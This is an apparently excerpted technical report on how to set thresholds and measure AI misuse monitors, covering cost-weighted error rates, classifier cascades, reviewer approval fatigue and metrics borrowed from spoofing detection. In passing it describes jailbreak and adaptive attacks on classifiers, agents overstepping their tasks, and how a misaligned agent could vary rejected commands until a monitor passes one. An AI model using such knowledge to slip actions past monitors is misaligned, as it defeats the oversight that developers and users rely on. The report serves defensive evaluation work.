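Google DeepMind had to make this choice for the probes that detect cyberattack requests to Gemini. Kramár and colleagues set each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted average of its error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for misses, and 2 for false alarms on hard benign cases. The hard cases are legitimate security questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how a past breach happened.

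It would be easy to read these weights as a judgment that one false alarm is ten times as bad as one miss. But they multiply error rates, not numbers of errors, so they combine the cost ratio with the base rate π:

$$\frac{5}{50} = \frac{C_{\text{miss}}}{C_{\text{fa}}} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

If 1 prompt in 1,000 is harmful, the weights imply that a miss costs about 100 times as much as a false alarm, almost the same ratio as in the worked example. If 1 in 100,000 is harmful, they imply a ratio of about 10,000. A team can therefore put most of the weight on false alarms and still believe that a miss is far worse.

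The same applies to the low weight on hard benign cases. If they make up less than about 4% of benign traffic, a weight of 2 makes each false alarm on them count for more than one on an ordinary prompt. (This weight affected only the final test score. The validation data, which determined the threshold, contained no hard benign cases.)

Kramár and colleagues first gave misses a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because too many attacks were getting through. They published results for both weights across the main text and an appendix. The table compares the two sets of results for the probe design the team selected for further tests.

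| Error on test data | Misses weighted 1 | Misses weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary very long prompts flagged | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Hard benign prompts flagged | 2.0% | 6.7% |
| Hard benign conversations flagged | 1.6% | 11.5% |
| Short attacks missed | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 10.0% | 3.0% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation missed | 39.4% | 26.3% |
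| Known jailbreaks missed | 7.7% | 2.4% |
| Adaptive attacks missed | 69.6% | 42.5% |

Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. For the adaptive attacks, a language model rewrote each harmful request to disguise it, and another model checked that the disguised request still drew a harmful answer. The attacker had one attempt per request. In earlier tests, ten rounds with feedback had worked no better than ten fresh attempts, but either would succeed more often than a single try. A persistent attacker could therefore exceed the 42%.

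The team changed the weights after seeing the error rates, so the weights partly reflect what it was willing to accept and are not an independent estimate of costs. In a separate automated search for new probe designs, the team minimised the largest of several weighted error rates, with a weight of 200 on false alarms from ordinary traffic and 4 on misses. This is minimax with costs included, and it treats a 0.1% false-alarm rate and a 5% miss rate as equally bad.

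Even when the costs are known exactly, a high miss rate can minimize total cost if harm is rare and attacks are strong. In the worked example, if attackers lower the scores of harmful inputs by 1, the best threshold is 2.27, with 23% misses and 1.2% false alarms. But the probe had problems beyond its threshold. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose language model prompted to look for attacks, missed only 21% of the adaptive ones and flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts. Both rates were lower than the probe's, so no choice of weights explains the difference. The probe's advantage is that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

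### A monitor that refused 44% of traffic

In 2025 Anthropic tested classifiers meant to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), training starts from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for each category. The team then varies them by translating, paraphrasing and applying known evasion techniques, and adds ordinary benign text. One classifier reads the user's request. Another scores the answer after every token (a word or part of one) and stops the answer if the score gets too high.

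Sharma and colleagues designed the prototype to prioritize robustness, and it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. They invited 405 people to attack it, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that works on nearly every question in a field. In an estimated 4,700 hours, no participant got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the team considered the refusal rate impractical.

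For the next version, the researchers capped false alarms. They looked for the thresholds that caught the most attacks while adding no more than half a percentage point to the flag rate on one set of real conversations, with limits of 5% on two other sets. A version covering chemical weapons blocked over 95% of automated attacks of kinds it had not trained on, compared with 14% for the model alone. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

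Most of the improvement seems to have come from a better classifier. When the team applied the new methods to the prototype's task, refusals fell to about 1.7% of traffic, and fewer of the sampled earlier attacks succeeded. That comparison somewhat favours the new version, because people had designed those attacks to beat the prototype. Still, moving a threshold could not have reduced both false alarms and misses at once.

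Sharma and colleagues found that training on harmless categories improved robustness by over 40%. This makes sense when a cap on false alarms determines the threshold, because a classifier that recognises benign requests better can use a lower threshold before it reaches the cap.

An average over all traffic can hide frequent false alarms for a few users. The chemical-weapons classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They also blocked 3.4% of ordinary users' chemistry questions, in addition to the 3.6% that the model already refused. Larger classifiers flagged fewer of the exam questions at the same level of robustness, which suggests that many of these false alarms occurred because the classifiers were weak at chemistry. Until that improves, working chemists will face false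 alarms much more often than the 0.38-point average implies.

The harm from a miss also varies, because one answer rarely enables an attack by itself. Sharma and colleagues sketch a simple model in which a novice needs help with many steps in turn. Guided by their most successful attacker's results, they assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of detailed help with all ten steps of a project is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. La Malfa and colleagues studied the opposite situation, where a single miss in a long conversation can be enough to cause harm. A universal jailbreak would break the independence assumption, since an attacker could use it at every step. A developer could therefore tolerate scattered misses much more easily than a universal jailbreak.

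### What happens after an alarm

How much harm a false alarm does depends on what it triggers. If it blocks a person's request, they lose a legitimate answer and may stop using the service. Blocking one step of an AI agent's work can do less harm. The Decoder reports that when the classifier in Claude Code stops a risky command, Claude looks for another way to do the job. The story generator in Redwood's injury study could also try again, which is why its filter could flag a quarter of harmless sentences.

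Letting an agent retry after a rejection makes false alarms less harmful, but it also gives a misaligned agent more chances to get a harmful action past the monitor. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the monitor sees only the current action, such an agent can keep varying a rejected command until one version passes.

If a person took two minutes to check each alarm, the 197,000 false alarms in the table above would take about 6,600 hours to review, and the 5,000 would take about 165. Reviewers can also become less careful as alarms pile up. Users of Claude Code who had to approve every command gradually stopped paying close attention to what they were approving, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue.

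Human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, according to Anthropic figures from August 2026 cited in Hyrax. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not depend on session length.

If reviewers tire in this way, a false alarm takes minutes to dismiss and also makes them more likely to approve the next harmful action. The cost formula leaves out this second effect because it treats the harm from each error as fixed. A lower threshold could then lead reviewers to let more harmful actions through, even though the monitor itself misses fewer. Reviewers who see fewer and better-chosen alarms may do much better than these testers did.

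### Sending alarms to a stronger monitor

A developer can make a sensitive monitor practical by sending its alarms to a stronger monitor before blocking anyone. In this arrangement, called a cascade, a monitor that is cheap to run checks everything, and a more expensive one checks only what the first flags.

Suppose, in the unattacked example with 1 harmful case in 1,000, that each second check costs a hundredth as much as a wrongly blocked case. Suppose also that the stronger monitor wrongly confirms 1% of the benign cases it receives and wrongly clears 2% of the harmful ones. Escalating a case with probability of harm p is then worthwhile when

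$$0.98 \times 99\,p \;>\; 0.01 + 0.01\,(1-p).$$

The left side is the expected saving from catching harm. The right side is the cost of the check plus the expected cost of blocking someone by mistake. The first monitor should escalate anything with more than about a 0.02% chance of harm, so its threshold is 1.6. It escalates about 55,000 of a million cases. The cascade wrongly blocks about 540 benign cases and misses 28 harmful ones. Its total cost is about 3,900 units, compared with 12,600 for the best single threshold, and it makes fewer errors of both kinds.

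*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the two-stage successor to Anthropic's 2025 system. A linear probe scores every exchange as the model writes, using a weighted sum of the model's internal activations. When that score passes a threshold, a separately trained language model also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weights. The system ran on real traffic for a month, recording its decisions without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the full system would have refused 0.05%, which is fewer than one in a hundred of those escalated.

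The probe's training also reflects the cost of false alarms. Because one high score can stop an answer, a brief spike in a harmless exchange does as much damage as a sustained error. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's scores over 16 tokens, then weight the loss at each position t by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s} e^{z_s/\tau}},$$

where z_t is the averaged score and τ sets how strongly the largest scores dominate. In a harmless exchange, the most suspicious moment gets the most weight, so training pushes it down. In a harmful exchange, the probe does not have to recognise harm in an innocent opening, as long as it becomes confident later. An ordinary loss would instead train it to be unsure about every opening that could lead either way.

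People attacked each of four versions with eight test questions. The table counts serious weaknesses, meaning attacks that got more than five of the questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses | Attack attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
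| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly uses the least compute, about a fortieth of what the single classifier uses. Its robustness is harder to rank, because one weakness in 198,000 attempts is statistically compatible with the rates for all the other systems. In about 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight questions at half the detail. In paid testing of the cascade of two classifiers, no single attack got answers to all the test questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's, but experts outside that programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

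The paper contrasts its system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 2025 system's 0.38%. But in the paper's own comparison, the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so the cascade explains little of the difference between 0.38% and 0.05%.

A second monitor usually adds misses, because it can clear a harmful case that the first caught. In Claude Code's two-stage classifier, the second stage removed most false alarms but more than doubled the misses on real overstepping actions. gu-log (2026) also relays Anthropic's results on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, where misses rose from 1.8% to 5.7%. The second stage adds about 4 misses per 100 of these attacks and prevents about 8 false alarms per 100 benign actions. If 1 action in 1,000 is an attack, the second stage is worth having unless a miss is worse than about 2,100 false alarms, in which case blocking on the first stage alone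 would be better.

Cascades can also let the cheap monitor decide more cases on its own. In the version Kramár and colleagues tested, the probe passes prompts with low scores and flags those with high scores, so only the uncertain ones in between go to the language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either monitor alone, though the error bars were wide, and it cost roughly a fiftieth as much as using Flash for every prompt.

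This works only if the first monitor's confident scores are reliable. In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) tested a cascade in which 847 text-matching rules decided any step of an agent's work that they scored with high confidence and left the rest to a language model. The cascade flagged 44% of clean sessions and caught 76% of those in which the agent went beyond its task. The language model alone flagged 5.6% and caught 95%. Many of the cascade's false alarms never reached the language model because the rules had already decided those cases, so a first stage prone to false alarms needs to pass its alarms on for review.

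### How many alarms are real

Reviewers mostly experience a monitor through its precision, the share of its alarms that are real. With m for the miss rate, f for the false-alarm rate and π for the base rate,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)f}.$$

Felicia and colleagues calculated precision assuming that 8.1% of sessions are bad. The language model's precision was 60%. The rules caught 86% of the bad sessions but flagged 78% of clean ones, which gave a precision of 8.9%. Flagging sessions at random would give 8.1%, so a reviewer would learn almost nothing from an alarm. The 60% is uncertain because the false-alarm rate behind it comes from 6 flags in 108 clean sessions, and the data are compatible with anything from about 42% to 77%. If only 1 session in 1,000 were bad, the language model's precision would fall to 1.7%.

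Caldwell and colleagues present a similar trade-off directly to developers. They study agents that test clients' computer systems for weaknesses and must stay within the clients' limits. A language model judges each action before it runs. Five professional testers labelled 4,897 actions, and their majority vote classed 7.7% as violations. All five agreed on only 88% of the actions, so some of the judges' errors are on actions that people also disagree about.

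Caldwell and colleagues recommend GLM-5.2 as the judge for teams that need to control costs and Claude Opus 4.8 for teams that cannot tolerate a miss. GLM-5.2, which receives the user's request and the agent's earlier actions, caught 87% of violations with a precision of 50%. Claude Opus 4.8, which receives only the request and the proposed action, caught 94% with a precision of 39% and flagged 19% of all actions.

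For every 1,000 actions, the cautious judge catches about 5 more violations and raises about 49 more false alarms. Ignoring the cost of running the judges, it is the better choice if a miss is worse than about 9 false alarms. Missing a violation that could break a client's production system easily meets that condition.

The condition is much harder to meet outside the benchmark, whose tasks are designed to tempt agents to overstep. If the two judges kept the same error rates but only 1 action in 1,000 was a violation, each additional violation caught would come with about 760 false alarms. Caldwell and colleagues warn that precision depends on the base rate of violations.

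Giving a monitor more information can help more than making its threshold stricter. When the judges saw only a general policy, seven of the eight caught almost no violations. When they also saw the user's request, they caught between 60% and 94%. An action that breaks one client's rules may be what another client asked for, so a judge often cannot tell from the action alone whether it is a violation.

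La Malfa and colleagues conclude that false alarms do not accumulate over a conversation, but they assume that each one spoils only a single turn. If an alarm ends the whole session, longer sessions are more likely to be interrupted by mistake. For example, a monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of steps, independently, would interrupt about 9.5% of harmless 100-step sessions.

For this reason, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, set their probe's threshold by session, allowing it to flag at most 5% of a deliberately difficult set of benign sessions. In new test sessions, the probe caught 93% of harmful passages and flagged 5.4% of benign sessions. It flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. In a replay of attacks recorded against the unmonitored model, it cut the estimated success rate from 8.3% to 0.6%, although those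 attackers had no chance to adapt to the probe.

These low false-alarm rates suggest that a specialised monitor can be sensitive without interrupting much ordinary work, but error rates can change sharply with the cases. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test whose prompts varied in how much damage a mistake could do. Of 253 actions, 142 overstepped what the user had allowed, and Claude Code let 115 of those through. It also blocked 22 of the 111 harmless actions. Its miss rate was therefore 81% and its false-alarm rate 20%, compared with the 17% and 0.4% that Anthropic measured on other actions. A developer who sets a threshold from published error rates could badly misjudge the harm from both misses and false alarms.

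## How to measure a monitor when errors cost different amounts

Most papers sum up a monitor's performance in a single number. This can mislead an overseer who needs very few misses, because the usual measures either describe performance at a threshold the overseer would never use or average over many such thresholds.

### Five common measures

Models A and B, whose ROC curves cross, illustrate the problem. A gives a few harmful cases low scores, while B scores nearly all of them moderately high. The table compares the models on five common measures:

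- Accuracy is the share of all cases that the monitor gets right.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful cases it flags and the share of benign cases it passes.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the share of harmful cases flagged.
- The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random benign one.
- The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally frequent.

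Half of the cases are harmful, and the first three measures use each model's equal-error threshold.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.3% | 90.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | 93.3% | 90.9% |
| F1 | 0.933 | 0.909 |
| AUC | 0.978 | 0.963 |
| EER (lower is better) | 6.7% | 9.1% |
| Benign cases flagged when 1% of harmful cases are missed | 56% | 20% |

A scores better than B on all five measures, but an overseer who can accept a miss rate of at most 1% would have to flag almost three times as many benign cases with A as with B.

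Accuracy becomes even less useful when harm is rare. If 1 case in 1,000 is harmful, a monitor that flags nothing is 99.9% accurate, while model B is only 68% accurate when set to miss 0.1% of harmful cases. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem, but it gives equal weight to a one-point rise in the miss rate and a one-point rise in the false-alarm rate, even when the two errors have different consequences.

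F1 depends on the share of cases that are harmful. Model A's F1 of 0.933 would fall to 0.027 if only 1 in 1,000 cases were harmful, even with the same monitor and threshold. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) avoids F1 because harm is much more common in a benchmark than in real traffic.

AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, but it covers every threshold, including many that nobody would use. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* retrained a probe to concentrate on the part of the ROC curve below 10% false alarms. Its AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a threshold meant to allow at most 10% false alarms, it caught 81% of positive cases instead of 78% and raised fewer false alarms. The result was exploratory, and a similar attempt at a 5% limit reduced detection from 72% to 57%.

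### From equal error rates to stated costs

Researchers who detect fake voices have spent years moving away from the EER. Some banks verify callers by voice, and an attacker may try to get in with synthetic, converted or replayed speech. The ASVspoof competitions test detectors for such fakes, and in 2015 and 2017 they ranked the detectors by EER.

In 2018, Kinnunen and colleagues argued that the EER is a poor measure for telephone banking, because nearly all callers are genuine. They also noted that a detector works alongside a system that checks the speaker's identity, so missing a poor imitation does little harm if the identity check rejects it. Their tandem detection cost function therefore adds up the costs of four events: the detector rejects a genuine customer, the identity check rejects a genuine customer, both systems accept an ordinary impostor, or both accept a fake. They set the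 cost of wrongly accepting a caller at ten times that of wrongly rejecting a customer.

They calculated this cost for the ten best entries from each competition, assuming that 0.1%, 1% or 5% of callers were fakes. At the lowest rate the detectors had similar costs, but at higher rates the differences grew and some rankings changed. The differences grew because a detector could reduce the cost more when fakes were more common. In the 2015 data, even a perfect detector would have reduced the cost by only 3% compared with having none if 0.1% of callers were fakes, but by 61% if 5% were.

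The 2019 competition made the tandem cost its main measure and kept the EER as a secondary one, according to *ASVspoof 2019* (2021). The evaluation plan for the next round, *ASVspoof 2021* (2021), did the same. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *ASVspoof 5*, then replaced the EER for detectors tested on their own. Their measure is the cost formula from the start of this report, divided by C_miss × π so that a detector that passes everything scores 1:

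$$\text{DCF} = m + \beta f, \qquad \beta = \frac{C_{\text{fa}}}{C_{\text{miss}}} \cdot \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

Here m is the share of fakes that the detector accepts, and f is the share of genuine recordings that it rejects. (The competition papers swap the terms "miss" and "false alarm".) Wang and colleagues set the cost of a miss at 10, the cost of a false alarm at 1 and the base rate of fakes at 5%, so β is 1.9. The false-alarm rate therefore gets almost twice the weight of the miss rate. Each miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, but the rarity of attacks outweighs that ratio, as it does with the Gemini probes.

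A β of 1.9 is fairly close to 1, so the new measure and the EER usually rank models similarly. *Unmasking Deepfakes* (2025) reports an exception. Its model with the lowest detection cost, 0.117, had an EER of 5.44%, which placed it outside the top ten by EER. Another model had a lower EER, 4.17%, but a slightly higher cost, 0.119. The paper suggests that the measure favours better-calibrated models, but the reported cost uses the best possible threshold for each model, so calibration can't affect it. The shapes of the ROC curves are a more likely explanation.

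Calibration does matter when the developer has to fix the threshold in advance. Wang and colleagues also calculated the cost at a preset threshold. The winning entry in the track that allowed outside training data had an EER of 2.59% and a lowest possible cost of 0.075, but its cost at the preset threshold was 1, the same as having no detector. The competition accepted a recording as genuine if its score was above −0.64, and this entry gave every recording a score between 0 and 1, so every fake was accepted. The third-placed entry had a lowest possible cost of 0.094 and a preset-threshold cost of 0.138, so it would have been far more useful than the winner without further adjustment.

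Recalibrating the scores can fix much of this. *WeDefense* (2026), which presents a toolkit for detecting fake audio, reports that recalibration reduced one detector's preset-threshold cost on the same competition's data from 0.417 to 0.224. Another detector's cost fell only from 0.887 to 0.723, and the paper warns that calibration often fails when test data differ from training data.

### The case for a measure without parameters

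Stated costs and base rates can look arbitrary. Nobody knows how often fakes occur, because nobody can count the undetected ones. In *t-EER*, Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues (2023) generally favour stating costs and base rates openly, but accept that they are hard to choose. They offer an alternative metric that needs neither. It is the error rate at the thresholds where the detector and the identity check together reject genuine customers, accept impostors and accept fakes at the same rate.

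For well-calibrated scores, the equal error rate (EER) is the overall error rate at the worst possible base rate, as in the minimax argument for balancing errors. It is therefore a good choice for an evaluator who knows nothing about the base rate and considers both errors equally bad.

But the EER still assumes equal costs. An evaluator who can state a cost ratio but not a base rate could instead report the expected cost at the worst base rate for that ratio. If a miss costs as much as 99 false alarms, this is the cost at the threshold where 99m equals f. That cost is 0.67 false alarms per case for model A and 0.27 for model B, so B does better by this measure.

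The EER remains popular partly because it is convenient. *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (November 2026) uses it as the main measure and adds the tandem cost on one of its two test sets. The other set has no scores from an identity check, so the study reports only the EER there.

### Reporting at a fixed rate

Evaluators can avoid stating costs by fixing one error rate and reporting the other, but which rate they fix can reverse a ranking. With the miss rate fixed at 1%, B raises far fewer false alarms than A. With the false-alarm rate fixed at 1%, A misses 14% of harmful cases and B misses 74%. A team with few reviewers has to fix the false-alarm rate, while an overseer with a ceiling on misses has to fix the miss rate. Reporting both results would show whether any threshold can satisfy both the team and the overseer.

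Test data give only estimates of these rates. Tong and colleagues designed the Neyman–Pearson ROC (NP-ROC) plot to show the uncertainty. For an overseer who caps misses, the horizontal axis shows a ceiling on the miss rate. Their order-statistic method calculates the ceiling that the miss rate at a given threshold will stay within with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Held-out benign cases then give upper and lower limits on the share of benign cases that the monitor passes at that threshold, and these limits form a band. One monitor is convincingly better than another at a given ceiling if its whole band lies above the other's there.

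In a simulation with 1,000 examples, the plot showed that one of two classifiers was better for ceilings below 5%, but not for all higher ceilings. On gene data from 498 neuroblastoma patients, the bands for penalised logistic regression and a random forest overlapped at every ceiling, so it was unclear which was better. An ordinary ROC plot without bands could easily have made one look better.

### When the cost ratio is disputed

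If people disagree about the cost ratio, an evaluator can plot each monitor's lowest achievable cost at every ratio in the disputed range. The table lists these costs for models A and B, assuming equal numbers of harmful and benign cases. Costs are per 1,000 cases, and one unit is the cost of one false alarm.

| Cost ratio | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 85 |
| 3 | 131 | 112 |
| 10 | 264 | 144 |
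| 99 | 500 | 205 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 264 |

The costs are equal at a ratio of about 2.1. People who put the ratio anywhere between 10 and 1,000 can therefore agree on B, though they would still need to agree on a threshold.

The base rate can also change which monitor has the lower cost, because misses count for less when harm is rare. If only 1% of cases are harmful, the crossing point rises to a ratio of about 200, and at 1 in 1,000 to about 2,100. At either rate, A has the lower cost for someone who puts the ratio at 99, but B is still better for an overseer with a strict ceiling on misses. The plot would be more realistic if the evaluator chose each threshold on separate data, because the lowest cost on the test data assumes a perfect choice of threshold.

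### A monitor with no usable low-alarm setting

Pramod and colleagues hold the false-alarm rate fixed in their benchmark, which contains about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents. In some, a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. In others, a tool result such as an email contains a malicious instruction (a prompt injection). Most of the 17 monitor configurations are language models that rate suspicion from 1 to 10.

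One way to measure a monitor is to find a threshold that flags at most 10% of benign transcripts, then count how many harmful ones it catches. Whether a threshold meets this limit depends only on benign traffic, so a developer can apply the same limit without knowing how common misuse is.

Some monitors can't meet the limit at all. On the injection transcripts, a monitor that judged the intent of the whole conversation gave its top score to 63% of benign transcripts, so any threshold that flagged anything would flag at least 63% of them. Another monitor would flag at least 86%. The benign transcripts in this test also contained the malicious instruction, but the agent had refused to follow it. These monitors seem to have reacted to the instruction itself.

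Finer scores would help only if they ranked harmful transcripts above benign ones, but the first monitor's ranking was close to chance, with an AUC of 0.52. The same language model did much better when asked to judge the agent's actions instead, catching 99.7% of the injection attacks within the 10% limit.

A high detection rate can also hide badly timed alarms. Pramod and colleagues count an alarm as well timed if it comes between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful goal. The monitor that judged whole conversations caught 96% of the split-up attacks, but its first alarm fell within this window in only 17% of them. The best monitor reached 50%. Most of the badly timed alarms were early, which might be acceptable if stopping a suspicious user early does little harm. Counting alarms up to four messages before the window as well timed raised the share of well-timed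 alarms by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors they checked.

These timing results are somewhat optimistic, because Pramod and colleagues chose the best threshold using the test transcripts. With thresholds fixed on separate data, the share of well-timed alarms on split-up attacks fell by about 12 percentage points on average. The 10% limit also applies only to the average over all benign traffic, so the rate can be higher for some kinds of transcript. When an agent refused a harmful request at the point where it would first have done harm, monitors that judged actions still flagged 28–48% of these transcripts with most language models.

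### From probe scores to alarms

A high AUC on new data shows that a model's activations contain a useful signal, but showing that an alarm works takes more evidence. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* requires developers to fix a threshold on separate data, then show that it stays within the false-alarm limit and catches enough harm in new cases. None of the four tasks it examined met this standard. The monitors in the first two rows of the table combined activations with visible text, and the others used activations alone.

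| Prediction | AUC | Caught at 5% limit | Caught at 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an input is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |
| Whether a model will refuse | 0.935 | 72% | 78% |
| Whether an agent will obey an injected instruction | 0.922 | 0% | 11% |
| Whether a web agent will fail its task | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold |

The monitors failed for different reasons. On the first two tasks, they stayed within their false-alarm limits but ranked too many positive cases among the most suspicious-looking negative ones. On the third, one probe caught none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% limit. Two other monitors were set to allow 10% false alarms but produced 18.7% and 20% on new cases. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of a rate of 18.7% or more would have been about 0.2%.

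The web-agent test had only 23 independent benign examples, too few to set a threshold. For 95% confidence, the method needs 29 to limit the false-alarm rate to 10% and 59 to limit it to 5%. Without a threshold, the monitor raised no alarms, and reporting this as a false-alarm rate of zero would have made it look successful.

Developers also have to decide whether to count each attempt or each task as one case. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 40% of tasks with ten attempts would have at least one. The injection test therefore counted alarms over ten attempts at each task. An average over tasks can still hide a high false alarm rate on some kinds of task. At the 5% limit, a monitor that used only visible text flagged 2.7% of safe cases overall but 14.3% of those involving Slack, the workplace messaging service.

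The injection test had fewer positive cases than its planned minimum of 40, and both agent tests used a single small model, so these results don't show that activation monitors generally fail. The cyber-misuse probe that Alfano and colleagues tested came close to its intended false-alarm rate on new sessions.

### Rare misses in small samples

A monitor that misses none of n independent harmful cases in testing could still have a true miss rate as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is at most 1% therefore takes about 300 such cases with no misses. Ten attempts at the same task may provide little more evidence than one case, because their results are likely to be similar.

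Ziegler and colleagues recorded 2 misses in 2,447 injurious snippets, a rate of 0.08%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01% to 0.3%. Their worst classifier missed 3, or 0.12%.

Reliably telling apart two classifiers with true miss rates of 0.08% and 0.12% would take about 100,000 snippets that contain an injury, assuming the classifiers' mistakes are unrelated. Only 2.4% of the test snippets contained one, so people would have to label about four million. Ziegler and colleagues call random sampling very expensive for classifiers this reliable and suggest trying statistical methods designed for rare failures.

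The labels also have to be almost perfect. If people had wrongly marked 1 in 10,000 of the harmless test snippets as injurious, about ten snippets would have been mislabeled. The classifier would have correctly passed about seven of them, and each would have counted as a miss.

### Test sets built from failures

Developers can find failures faster by having people search for them, but the resulting examples can't be used to estimate the miss rate of the model they fooled. Ziegler and colleagues' tool accepted only snippets that the classifier under attack had let through, so that classifier misses all of them at the threshold used to collect them.

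Testing other classifiers on the same examples is more informative. Ziegler and colleagues attacked four successive classifiers and tried each set of attacks on all four. Later classifiers generally missed fewer of the attacks made against the others. Attacks made against the final classifier also worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, which suggests that adversarial training had left old weaknesses in place rather than created new ones.

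Such comparisons can still favour models that differ from the one under attack. For *ASVspoof 5*, contributors tuned their fakes against stand-in detectors, so the attacks did not target any competitor's entry directly. But the organisers also used two of the stand-in designs, AASIST and RawNet2, for their baselines. In the track that limited training data, those baselines came 28th and 31st of 33. Wang and colleagues suggest that more varied recordings and more advanced attacks may explain the poor results, but the tuning may also have contributed.

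A fairer comparison is to attack every model afresh and measure the effort needed to find a failure. Ziegler and colleagues randomly assigned each contractor a classifier each day, without revealing which one, so that each classifier received about the same amount of attack effort. They then divided the total time by the number of successful attacks, counting only snippets that other people had confirmed were injurious. By this measure, adversarial training doubled the time needed to find a failure.

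The result depends on who is attacking. Contractors tended to submit borderline injuries, especially against the more robust classifiers, while the researchers used other strategies and found more blatant ones. Severity therefore needs to be measured separately. One researcher rated ten successful attacks on each classifier, without knowing which classifier each had fooled, and found those on the later classifiers somewhat less severe. This is weak evidence from a small sample and a single rater, but a count of failures alone would not have shown the difference.
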